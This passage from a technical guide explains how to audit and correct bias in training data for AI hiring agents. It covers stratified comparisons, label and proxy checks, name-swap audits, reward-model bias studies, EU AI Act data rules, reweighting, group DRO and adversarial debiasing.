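Men have a 40-point advantage overall, but women did at least as well wherever both applied for the same type of job. The gap comes from the education jobs, for which only women applied and nobody was accepted. A developer who saw only the totals might try to correct decisions about board jobs, where there is no disparity in these records.

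Stratifying can also hide discrimination, for instance if an adviser had steered the women towards education. Sometimes it shows a gap that is not visible in the totals, as it did for women in mid-salary jobs in Barcelona. It makes sense to report both the totals and the results for each stratum.

Ten applicants are too few to distinguish bias from chance. Kamiran and Calders describe the usual test, which divides the gap by its standard error. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ with acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error is approximately √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂). With five people in each group it is 28 percentage points, so a 40-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 500 in each group it would be 2.8 points, and the same gap would be 14 standard errors. In a very large dataset even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the developer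 should report the gap's size as well as its significance.

What this comparison can't show is whether the labels are wrong or the groups really differ.

### Test whether the labels measure what they claim

One way to find out is to have a second panel label a sample of the same cases without names or other signs of group membership. If the panel approves about as many members of group A as the original recruiters did, but many more members of group B, the original labels are suspect.

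The developer should also compare the labellers with one another. Kamiran and Calders imagine a survey in which each researcher visits hospitals in one region and judges whether patients are anxious. If the researcher covering Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, people in Eindhoven will appear unusually anxious in the data. The same thing happens in hiring when one strict recruiter handles most of the applications from one district. Giving all the labellers some of the same cases would expose the difference.

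Another test is to compare how well people performed after they were hired. If those from group B outperform those from group A, recruiters may have held group B to a higher standard. This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Its known weakness is that average performance can differ even under a single standard, for instance if one group includes more outstanding applicants.

Large preference datasets hold too many labels for people to recheck, but software can search them for contradictions. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) does this for HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that records which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The method scored how well each label fitted those of similar records and flagged the 8,500 most unusual, 5.3% of the data. A language model then compared each flagged record with the similar record that contradicted it most, and confirmed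 a contradiction in 41% of cases. This process identified 3,873 flawed records, including some in which raters had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

The method detects inconsistency rather than bias. If every rater shares a prejudice, their labels agree with one another and the method misses it.

### Predict the protected attribute

To find proxies, the developer trains a separate classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other data. If the classifier is accurate on records it hasn't seen, the agent's model could infer the attribute too.

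Accuracy is a poor measure here because a classifier that always predicts "man" is 90% accurate if 90% of applicants are men. A better measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The developer then retrains the classifier without one feature, or one set of related features, at a time. If the AUC drops sharply, the removed features are a strong proxy, as languages were for ethnicity in the Singapore résumé experiment. If no single removal makes much difference, the signal is spread across many features, as it was for gender.

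A successful classifier shows only that the information is available. The developer can decide what to do about a proxy by checking whether it predicts a trustworthy outcome among people of the same group. If postcode reveals ethnicity but doesn't predict job performance within any ethnic group, there is little reason to keep it. If it also predicts performance within groups, removing it will reduce accuracy somewhat, and someone has to decide whether the accuracy is worth the risk.

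If a classifier fails to detect bias in the training data, that is only weak evidence that the data is unbiased, unless the classifier is about as capable as the agent's own model. A program that counts words may miss cues that a large language model picks up easily.

### Inspect intersections

A dataset can look balanced on each attribute and still be skewed for combinations of them. Suppose recruiters advanced 60% of white men and 60% of Black women, but 40% of white women and 40% of Black men. If the four groups are the same size, the selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants.

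Combining characteristics quickly produces small groups. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so a dataset of 2,000 people has an average of 50 in each. At a selection rate of 50%, the standard error for a group of 50 is about 7 percentage points. A developer who tests all 40 combinations at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about two false alarms even if there is no bias. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance, based on past complaints or known patterns of discrimination, and collect more data for those. Galdón-Clavell reported combinations only where the groups were large enough for reliable conclusions.

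### Swap the names in an agent's task records

The checks described so far work for tables of people and outcomes. An agent also learns from task records, such as transcripts of recruiters at work. In these records, the developer can change a candidate's name and any matching pronouns, then ask a reviewer to judge, using written criteria, whether each recorded step would still be justified.

A reviewer can check a record for bias by changing the person's name and rereading it. Suppose a recruiter orders an extra identity check on an applicant with a foreign-sounding name. If the reviewer changes the name to Emily, the check has no evident reason. Similarly, an assessment's remark that a woman "may not want to travel with young children" looks odd with a man's name, and the reviewer can remove it or drop the record. The developer should also count how often each group's records contain extra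 steps, since a pattern of unreasonable checks may not be visible in a single record.

The recorded action stays fixed, so this check can't show what the recruiter would have done with another name. It works only on stated reasons and visible steps. If a record contains only "reject", the reviewer has nothing to assess and the developer has to compare rates instead.

Changing the race or gender in a prompt should sometimes change the response. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and used language models to sort them by whether the response should change. In 1,737 pairs it should stay the same, as with a request for cooking instructions. In 379 it should change, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, such as requests for advice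 before a blind date, it may do either. The models followed a policy that the researchers had developed with experts, and the researchers acknowledge that it involves contestable moral judgements.

Medical records need particular care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritize emergency patients, swaps each patient's gender and name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies the same. It excludes 22 cases from the swaps because they involve sex-specific conditions, such as pregnancy or prostate complaints.

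A name can also signal more than the developer intends. Morla and colleagues note that names suggesting race also suggest social class and familiarity, and that no test using names alone can fully separate these. Controls help with part of this problem. *EQUITRIAGE* includes swaps within one group, such as Keisha for Aaliyah, where race and gender stay the same and so can't explain any difference in a model's answers. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), which tests a search component an agent might use to find candidates, adds pairs of names that are about equally common. This matters because a model may be reacting to how rare a name is. Language models split unfamiliar words into fragments, and the software split 44 of the study's 60 names.

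### Compare preference labels across matched sets

A developer can check preference labels directly by writing matched prompts that differ only in a detail that indicates the user's group, giving each version to different raters, and seeing whether they choose the same response. For large existing datasets, it is more practical to test the reward model, a program trained on the labels to score new responses during the agent's training.

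Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, had reward models choose between two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". An unbiased model would pick each copy half the time. A model trained on legal advice from Reddit, where the labels came from users' upvotes, picked the woman's copy about 90% of the time. It also picked "I am black" over "I am white" about 79% of the time. A general preference for personal introductions may partly explain these results, because the model picked "I am a man" over no introduction in 93% of comparisons.

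Kumar and colleagues trained seven language models on this data, found strong effects in all of them, and concluded that the bias comes from the dataset. That is plausible, although the models had probably already learned from much of the same web text.

Demir and colleagues kept the response identical and changed only the person described in the prompt. Their reward model scored the response higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 73.8%, the opposite direction from the Reddit model. The two experiments put the group label in different places and used models trained on different data, so their results don't contradict each other. But a developer can't assume in advance which group a reward model will score higher.

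Some of these differences are more harmful than others. Many training methods compare only responses to the same prompt, so a fixed bonus for white prompts cancels out. In this experiment, however, the bonus varied with the response. Responses that a model had written for white prompts scored 0.331 points higher under the white prompt than under the Black one, while responses written for Black prompts scored only 0.153 points higher. The reward model therefore somewhat favours responses tailored to the group named in the prompt. That part of the bonus doesn't cancel out, and it can teach an agent to answer the groups differently.

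A single overall score can hide biases that point in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and studied five closely. The leading models gave higher scores to sentences that contradict stereotypes about race and religion, but to stereotypical sentences about gender and profession. These biases averaged out to nearly zero. Models that ranked higher on a standard benchmark tended to avoid racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) but not gender stereotypes (−0.37), so choosing the top-ranked reward model doesn't replace checking for bias.

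Dialect can also signal group membership. Mire and colleagues used software to rewrite 1,843 test items in African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. On the rewritten items, 17 reward models picked the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and all 17 scored the rewritten responses lower. However, human judges had rated some of the software's output as only moderately natural. On texts that people had written in both varieties, 11 of the 17 models scored the African American Language versions higher, some only slightly. The loss of accuracy is a reason for concern, but the evidence that reward models generally score the dialect lower is weaker.

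The raters' views also matter. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups, and that instructing a model to take a group's perspective doesn't fully correct this.

### Sample the pretraining text

A pretraining dataset of a billion documents is too large to read in full, but reviewers can read a random sample to learn what is common in it. If they read 3,000 random documents and find none of a certain kind, they can be 95% confident that such documents make up less than about 0.1% of the dataset (3 divided by the sample size). The full dataset could still contain up to about a million of them.

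Rare material therefore needs a targeted search. A developer can pull out passages that mention both a group and an occupation, then have people read a sample. It also helps to sample what the filters removed. Jesse Dodge and colleagues, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), found that a list of banned words meant to keep offensive pages out of a widely used dataset had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

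Reading samples of the training data won't reveal how strongly a passage influenced the finished model. An employer that rents a model usually can't see the pretraining text, so it has to test the model's behaviour instead.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes several of these checks compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or prioritize emergency patients. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers training, validation and testing data. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must manage:

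- design choices, and how and where they collected the data
- preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning
- assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure
- the quantity and suitability of the data
- possible biases, especially where the system's outputs influence its later inputs, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them
- gaps in the data and how to fill them.

The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. The law sets no numerical threshold for these requirements. A citywide hiring dataset with nobody over 54 would probably fail them, but whether a smaller shortfall would is a matter of judgement.

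To check for bias, a provider may need data that EU privacy law specially protects, such as ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't specially protected, so these rules wouldn't have stopped anyone from recording gender in Barcelona. Until this year, Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data to detect and correct bias. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a.

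Processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be inadequate for the task. The provider must limit reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes. It must control and document who has access, and may not let other parties see the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

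Swapped names are synthetic data, so a provider should normally try them first. But they can't show the selection rates of real applicants, which seems a good reason to ask for real data. Two of the conditions may cause practical problems. Not sharing the data with other parties could hinder outside auditors, and a provider that deletes the data after one correction would have to collect it again for the next audit.

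The amendment also extended the permission to deployers, the organizations that use AI systems, and to systems and models that aren't high-risk. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, this is because bias can also arise from how deployers act, or in other systems, such as tools that assess applications for permits. The permission doesn't require these additional users to look for bias.

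Article 4a is already in force, so developers can start checking for bias before Article 10 applies to them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring. The amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, the rules now take effect on 2 August 2028.

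A system already in use before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore avoid Article 10 by installing a hiring agent in November 2027 and leaving its design unchanged, although developers revise most agents too often for the exemption to last. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. These would presumably include a platform like the one in Barcelona, if it counts as high-risk AI.

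## Reweighting the training data

A developer who finds that past recruiters favoured one group can reweight the training data, which keeps every record and changes only how much each one counts in training. A mistake on an example with weight 2 then counts as much as two mistakes on examples with weight 1. The developer sets the weights so that group and outcome are not associated in the weighted data.

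### Calculating the weights

If group and outcome were unrelated, the share of records in each combination of the two would be the product of their separate shares. Half of the ten invented applicants that Kamiran and Calders use are women, and recruiters accepted 60% of the ten. Accepted women should therefore make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the records, but they make up only 20%. The weight is the expected share divided by the observed share:

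w(group, outcome) = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

For accepted women this is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The other three weights follow in the same way.

| | Number | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Accepted men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

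In the weighted data, three of five men and three of five women are successful, so the original 40-point gap is zero. This works for any dataset in which every combination of group and outcome occurs. Multiplying a combination's observed share by its weight gives P(group) × P(outcome), so every group's weighted success rate equals the overall rate, here 60%.

Accepted women count for more and rejected women for less, but the total weight of the five women is still 5. Each group keeps its original share of the data, so this formula doesn't correct the underrepresentation of a group that makes up only 1% of the records. Fixing that requires more data on the group, or different weights that are larger for smaller groups.

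AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, includes this calculation. A developer should calculate the weights from the training data alone and test the model on unweighted records, because the applicants it is used on won't be weighted. The same arithmetic works for preference labels and agents' task records. It doesn't correct for unobserved outcomes, which require weights based on the chance of observing them.

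### What the weights cost in precision

Uneven weights make a dataset less informative, because the model relies heavily on a few records. The effective sample size measures the loss. If n independent values each have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². A plain average of m values has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the ten applicants, the weights add up to 10 and their squares to about 12.08, so the effective sample size is 100/12.08, or about 8.3.

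The loss can be much worse in a small group. Suppose recruiters accepted 450 of 900 applicants from group A and 5 of 100 from group B. The overall acceptance rate is 45.5% and group B's is 5%, so each accepted member of group B gets a weight of 45.5/5 = 9.1. The effective sample size is about 739 out of 1,000 for the whole dataset, but only about 22 out of 100 for group B. If one of those five acceptances was a clerical error, the model learns from it as if it had happened about nine times. Developers should therefore calculate the effective sample size separately for each group, because the overall figure can hide a large loss in a small one.

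The formula can fail for groups defined by two attributes. Two of Kamiran and Calders's ten applicants are non-native women, and recruiters rejected both. At the overall rate, 1.2 of them would have succeeded, but reweighting can't reach that figure because the data contains no accepted non-native women to weight. The developer has to find more records, merge groups or change labels.

Weighting for one attribute can also widen the gap on another. In the same table, recruiters accepted five of six native applicants and one of four non-native applicants, a gap of 58 points. The weights for sex increase this gap to 70 points, mainly because the only successful non-native applicant is a man, whose weight falls to 0.75, while the man with a weight of 2 is an unsuccessful non-native applicant. In the earlier example where recruiters favoured white men and Black women, every weight for sex would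 be 1, so weighting would change nothing.

### Relabelling and resampling

Kamiran and Calders compared reweighting with two related methods. The first, which they call massaging, changes some of the recorded outcomes. A preliminary model ranks the applicants by how likely they are to succeed. The developer then changes the highest-ranked rejected members of the disadvantaged group to "accepted", and the same number of the lowest-ranked accepted members of the other group to "rejected". The number of pairs to change is

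M = gap × (size of group 1 × size of group 2) / total

For the ten applicants, M is 0.4 × 25/10 = 1. The preliminary model gives one rejected woman a 40% chance of success, the highest among the rejected women, and one accepted man a 69% chance, the lowest among the accepted men. Swapping their outcomes closes the gap between the sexes. But the woman is native and the man is not, so after the swap all six native applicants have succeeded and all four non-native applicants have failed. Kamiran and Calders do not comment on this, but it shows why a developer should recheck every protected attribute after correcting one.

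The second method, resampling, suits software that can't use weights. It duplicates some records and drops others until each combination of group and outcome reaches its expected size. Uniform sampling picks these records at random, while preferential sampling picks those closest to the line between acceptance and rejection, on the theory that prejudice mostly affects close decisions.

The main test used the US Census Income data, in which the share of people earning over $50,000 is 19.45 points higher among men than among women. Preferential sampling reduced the gap in a decision tree's predictions from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. That tree had access to each person's sex when making predictions, but withholding it gave very similar results. For a model that predicts the most common outcome among the seven most similar people, preferential sampling cut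 the gap from 17.93 to 0.11 points. Reweighting kept accuracy high, but massaging and preferential sampling generally gave a better balance between high accuracy and a small gap.

The tree lost less than 2 points of accuracy, which is less than one might expect. Kamiran and Calders proved that if a perfect model must keep its total number of favourable decisions constant, each point of gap it closes lowers its accuracy by at least 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) points. In the census data that comes to about 0.44, so closing 13 points would lower a perfect model's accuracy by nearly 6. The tree probably lost less because the predictions that changed were mostly borderline, and many were already wrong. These figures also treat the recorded outcomes as correct. When the labels are past hiring decisions, some of the measured loss comes from no longer matching the decisions of prejudiced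 recruiters.

Massaging needs a preliminary model and replaces some recorded outcomes with ones that never happened, which could be hard to explain to an auditor. Reweighting needs no preliminary model and leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged, so it's a sensible first choice if the model accepts weights and no group is too small. Preferential sampling is worth trying if too much of the gap remains.

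### When part of the gap has a legitimate cause

All of these methods try to remove the whole gap, which is too much if part of it has an acceptable explanation. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, imagine a university that receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Medicine accepts 20% of applicants of either sex, and computer science accepts 40%. But 80% of the women apply for medicine and 80% of the men for computer science, so the university accepts 36% of men and 24% of women.

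Weights based on the totals would introduce a bias. Accepted women would get a weight of 1.25 and accepted men 0.83. In the weighted data for medicine, the acceptance rate would be about 25% for women and 16% for men, although the university had treated them identically. A model that used both sex and programme as inputs would learn to rate women higher than men.

The remedy is to correct the data within strata, here the two programmes. In a second version of the example, the university does discriminate. It accepts 15% of women and 25% of men in medicine, and 35% of women and 45% of men in computer science. Overall, it accepts 19% of women and 41% of men. Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that prejudice helped men about as much as it hurt women, so a fair rate for each programme is halfway between the rates for women and men, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those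 rates, the university would have accepted 24% of women and 36% of men. Of the 22-point gap, 12 points come from the choice of programme and 10 from discrimination.

Žliobaitė and colleagues removed the 10 points by relabelling and resampling within each programme, and weighting the applicants can remove them too. An accepted applicant's weight is the fair acceptance rate divided by the actual acceptance rate for applicants of the same sex in the same programme. A rejected applicant's weight is calculated the same way from the rejection rates.

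| | Actual acceptance rate | Fair rate | Weight if accepted | Weight if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, medicine | 15% | 20% | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Men, medicine | 25% | 20% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Women, computer science | 35% | 40% | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| Men, computer science | 45% | 40% | 0.89 | 1.09 |

Applying the ordinary formula separately to each programme is simpler but leaves some of the bias. It moves both sexes to the programme's overall acceptance rate, which is 17% in medicine and 43% in computer science. Medicine's rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women and the university discriminated against them. Across both programmes, the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates would still be 15.6 points, although the choice of programme explains only 12.

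Someone still has to decide which explanations are acceptable, and Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that choice to the law or to experts in the field. In the census data, family relationship statistically accounts for much of the income gap between men and women, but largely because it is a proxy for sex.

Correcting one set of strata can also disturb another. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) reports a test on the census data in which 97 of 376 subgroups still showed discrimination after relabelling within strata, and 108 did after resampling. Splitting the data further also shrinks the effective sample size, so one or two well-justified explanations are better than a long list.

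### Which group bears the cost

If the labels are accurate and the groups really do differ in how often the predicted event occurs, reweighting makes predictions worse for the group with the higher rate. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez et al., 2026) measured this effect by simulating 3,000 datasets for each of several combinations of group size and risk. The model had to detect an event such as an illness, so a false negative was a missed case.

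In one set of simulations, a minority making up 20% of the population had the condition more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%). Reweighting narrowed the gap between the two groups' false negative rates from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would not have noticed this harm.

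Group size matters because the weights pull each group towards an overall average that the majority largely determines. They multiply each group's odds of a positive label by the factor that makes them match the overall odds. In a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up evidence on a log-odds scale, this amounts to shifting the score of everyone in the group by the same amount towards the overall average. The majority therefore moves little, while the minority moves further. In the simulations, the higher-risk group's shift was −0.26 when it was the minority and −0.07 when it was the majority.

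Reweighting also only halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 points. Among otherwise similar people, belonging to the higher-risk group added 0.7 to the log-odds, but the weights cancel only the raw difference between the groups, about 0.34. Balanced training data therefore doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, even without proxies.

The effect helps when the records undercount one group's cases. If doctors screen a minority less often for postnatal depression, its recorded rate is too low, and reweighting will push its predicted risk up towards the true level. Ionescu and colleagues used accurate labels throughout, so their results show the harm from correcting data that didn't need it, but not how common that mistake is.

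### Why weights can fade in large networks

Weights matter when a model can't fit every training example, because they determine which errors add most to the training loss. A large neural network can often fit every example, including the mislabelled ones, leaving no errors for the weights to balance.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but this effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same weight but different random starting points agreed on 78%. The 82% figure compares majority votes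 over nine runs, which smooths out some randomness, but it still suggests that the weights made little difference.

Weights have little effect on the final boundary if a network keeps training after it classifies every example correctly. The margin, m, is the distance by which the network's score for an example falls on the correct side of the boundary. The usual training loss for a correctly classified example is roughly e^(−m). A weight of w makes it w × e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − ln w)), so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This is a big change when margins are around 5 and a trivial one when they are around 500. Because further training keeps increasing the margins, the final boundary comes to depend on where the closest examples lie.

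Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of this behaviour. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extended the negative result to methods that change the weights during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.)

Developers often stop training a language model well before this point. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, and the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

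Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain what the weights do early in training. They trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but took until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weights don't change the end result and only keep the rare classes from being learned last. Stopping early therefore preserves the benefit, as long as the developer chooses when to stop by checking results for the worst-treated group and not the average.

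### Restoring the effect

Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, can also help. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps a network's internal numbers small, restored some of the weights' influence by stopping the margins from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore their influence. The L2 method is awkward to use because the strength of the correction depends on both the penalty and the weights, and nobody has a simple rule for setting the two together.

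Subsampling, or discarding examples from the larger group, did change the networks' predictions, because removing examples changes which ones lie closest to the boundary and reweighting does not. The drawback is that subsampling loses data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites evidence that subsampling the majority can succeed in very large models where giving the minority more weight fails, although the two methods do about equally well on common benchmarks. It also cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning on a small, balanced dataset can produce a much more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, unbalanced one.

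Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces fixed weights with ones that follow the model's errors. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a model to minimize the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimize over models: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The algorithm starts with a weight for each group. At each step it draws some examples, raises the weights of groups with high losses, rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, and updates the model using the new weights. Groups on which the model does worst therefore gain influence over training, while the others lose it. The algorithm requires group labels only during training.

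Group DRO doesn't solve the fitting problem by itself. In one test, models were trained to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples were blond men. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but each classified only 41.1% of new photographs correctly in the group where it did worst. With a much stronger L2 penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training only 37.8%, so the improvement required both group DRO and the stronger penalty.

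Sagawa and colleagues then compared three methods after tuning the regularization and stopping point for each. "Fixed weights" here means training on every group equally often.

| Accuracy on the worst-treated group | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity photographs | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

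Fixed weights did well on the photographs. They did slightly worse than ordinary training on the text task, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the weights put too much emphasis on the rarest group and too little on the others. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ordinary training's.

Group DRO trains a model to predict the recorded labels well in every group, whereas Kamiran and Calders's weights are meant to equalize selection rates. If recruiters wrongly rejected many women, group DRO trains the model to reproduce those rejections. It therefore suits data with accurate labels and groups the model would otherwise predict poorly. When the labels themselves are biased, the Kamiran and Calders formula is more suitable.

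A cheaper option is to leave most of a trained network alone and retrain only its last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a case into a decision. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed that weights still work here, but that the usual ones are too small. To balance a rare outcome against a common one, developers normally give the rare one a weight of r, the number of common examples per rare one. The better weight is

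r + (r − 1) × δ / (2p − δ)

where p is the share of rare examples and δ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of training examples. Suppose 20% of examples are rare, so r is 4, and the layer has 512 inputs and 2,560 examples, so δ is 0.2. The weight should then be 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7. With 1,280 examples or fewer, δ is at least 2p, and no finite weight can make the error rates equal.

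Stromberg and colleagues derived this formula for an idealized dataset, so a developer should treat it as a starting point for tuning. In their experiments on photographs, smaller datasets also needed larger weights. In their theory, weighting beat subsampling when data was limited, the opposite of Byrd and Lipton's result. The results differ because a last layer usually can't fit every example, so weighting still affects which errors it makes.

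### Signs that reweighting has failed

The most useful check is to train a second model with the same data and settings but without reweighting the data, then compare the two models on unweighted test records. Training each version several times with different random starting points shows how much the results vary by chance.

| What to check | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted acceptance rates in the training data | They still differ between groups | A calculation error or an empty combination |
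| Effective sample size of each group | It is far below the number of people | A few records carry most of the weight |
| Selection rates of the two models | They are nearly the same | The model has fitted every example, or the software ignored the weights |
| The gap after each pass through the data | It narrows, then widens again | The weights are fading and training should stop earlier |
| Error rates for each group | One group's errors rise sharply | The groups' true rates differ |
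| Gaps by other attributes and within strata | A new gap appears | The correction has moved the disparity |

When reweighting narrows a gap in error rates, dividing the rise in one group's error rate by the reduction in the gap gives the share of the improvement that came from making that group worse off. Sometimes reweighting widens the gap instead. When Ionescu and colleagues repeated their minority example with a decision tree, the original gap in false negative rates was only 0.3 points, and reweighting created one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

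If a few records account for most of a group's weight, the developer can retrain the model several times, leaving out a different one of those records each time. If the group's selection rate varies widely between these runs, the correction depends on a handful of people and may not hold for new applicants.

Sometimes the weights pass every check and the new model still selects one group much more often. The cause may be proxies, because reweighting leaves every feature in place, including those that correlate with group membership.

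## Adversarial debiasing during training

Adversarial debiasing trains two models together: a predictor, which learns the task, and an adversary, which learns to predict each person's protected attribute from the predictor's output. If the adversary does better than chance, the training procedure adjusts the predictor to remove the information the adversary used. Developers don't have to list proxies for the attribute beforehand, because the adversary can detect this information whichever feature it came from.

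The best-known version of adversarial debiasing comes from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018). It works for any predictor that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss. These predictors include logistic regression and neural networks but not ordinary decision trees.

### The update rule

Let L_P be the predictor's loss on its task and L_A the adversary's loss when guessing the protected attribute. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is the direction in which small changes to the predictor's weights increase that loss fastest. At each step the adversary's own weights change to reduce L_A, while the predictor's weights move in the opposite direction to

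∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

The task gradient, ∇L_P, makes the predictor more accurate, but on its own it may also help the adversary. If relying more on postcode improves the predictions and also reveals race, the task gradient will increase the weight on postcode.

The projection is the part of the task gradient along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it leaves a step that, for small changes, doesn't affect the adversary's loss. The last term moves the weights in the direction that increases the adversary's loss, and α sets the size of that move. Zhang and colleagues keep this term because gradients calculated from small random batches of data are noisy, and without it the predictor would probably drift towards weights that lower the adversary's loss.

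Suppose a predictor has two weights, the task gradient is (2, 2), the adversary's gradient is (1, 0), α is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1.

| Update | Change in the two weights | Change in task loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only | −0.20, −0.20 | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| Without the projection | −0.15, −0.20 | −0.70 | −0.15 |
| Full rule | +0.05, −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.05 |

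Without the projection, the adversary still improves despite the penalty. With the full rule, the adversary gets worse, but the predictor learns its task less than half as fast.

### What the adversary has to see

The developer chooses a fairness criterion by choosing what information the adversary receives.

| Criterion | The adversary receives | It trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The predictor's output | Everyone |
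| Equalized odds | The output and the true label | Everyone |
| Equality of opportunity (equal false negative rates only) | The output | People with the favourable label |

Giving the adversary the label matters because the label may already reveal a lot about group membership. In the census test data that Zhang and colleagues used, 85% of the people with high incomes are men. An adversary given a person's income can therefore predict their sex fairly well without the predictor's output, and training penalizes the predictor only if its output improves that prediction. If the adversary is given only the output, training penalizes any difference in selection rates, including one that matches the labels exactly.

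"Output" here means the predicted probability, because a yes-or-no decision changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The "true label" is the label recorded in the dataset, so an equalized-odds adversary does not correct bias in those labels.

### A proxy cancelled by a negative weight

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a small artificial dataset. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1, recorded as r. Everyone has an unobserved quality that averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, and u and w are two noisy measurements of it. The model receives r and u and has to predict whether w is above zero. In hiring, u might be a test score and w a later measure of performance.

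Ordinary logistic regression learns a score of roughly 0.7u + 0.7r and converts it into a probability. Using r makes the predictions more accurate because w is above zero for 76% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. Deleting r would not remove the bias, because u is higher on average in group 1 and so acts as a proxy for r.

With an adversary for demographic parity, the model instead learns roughly

0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6 = 0.6(u − r) + 0.6

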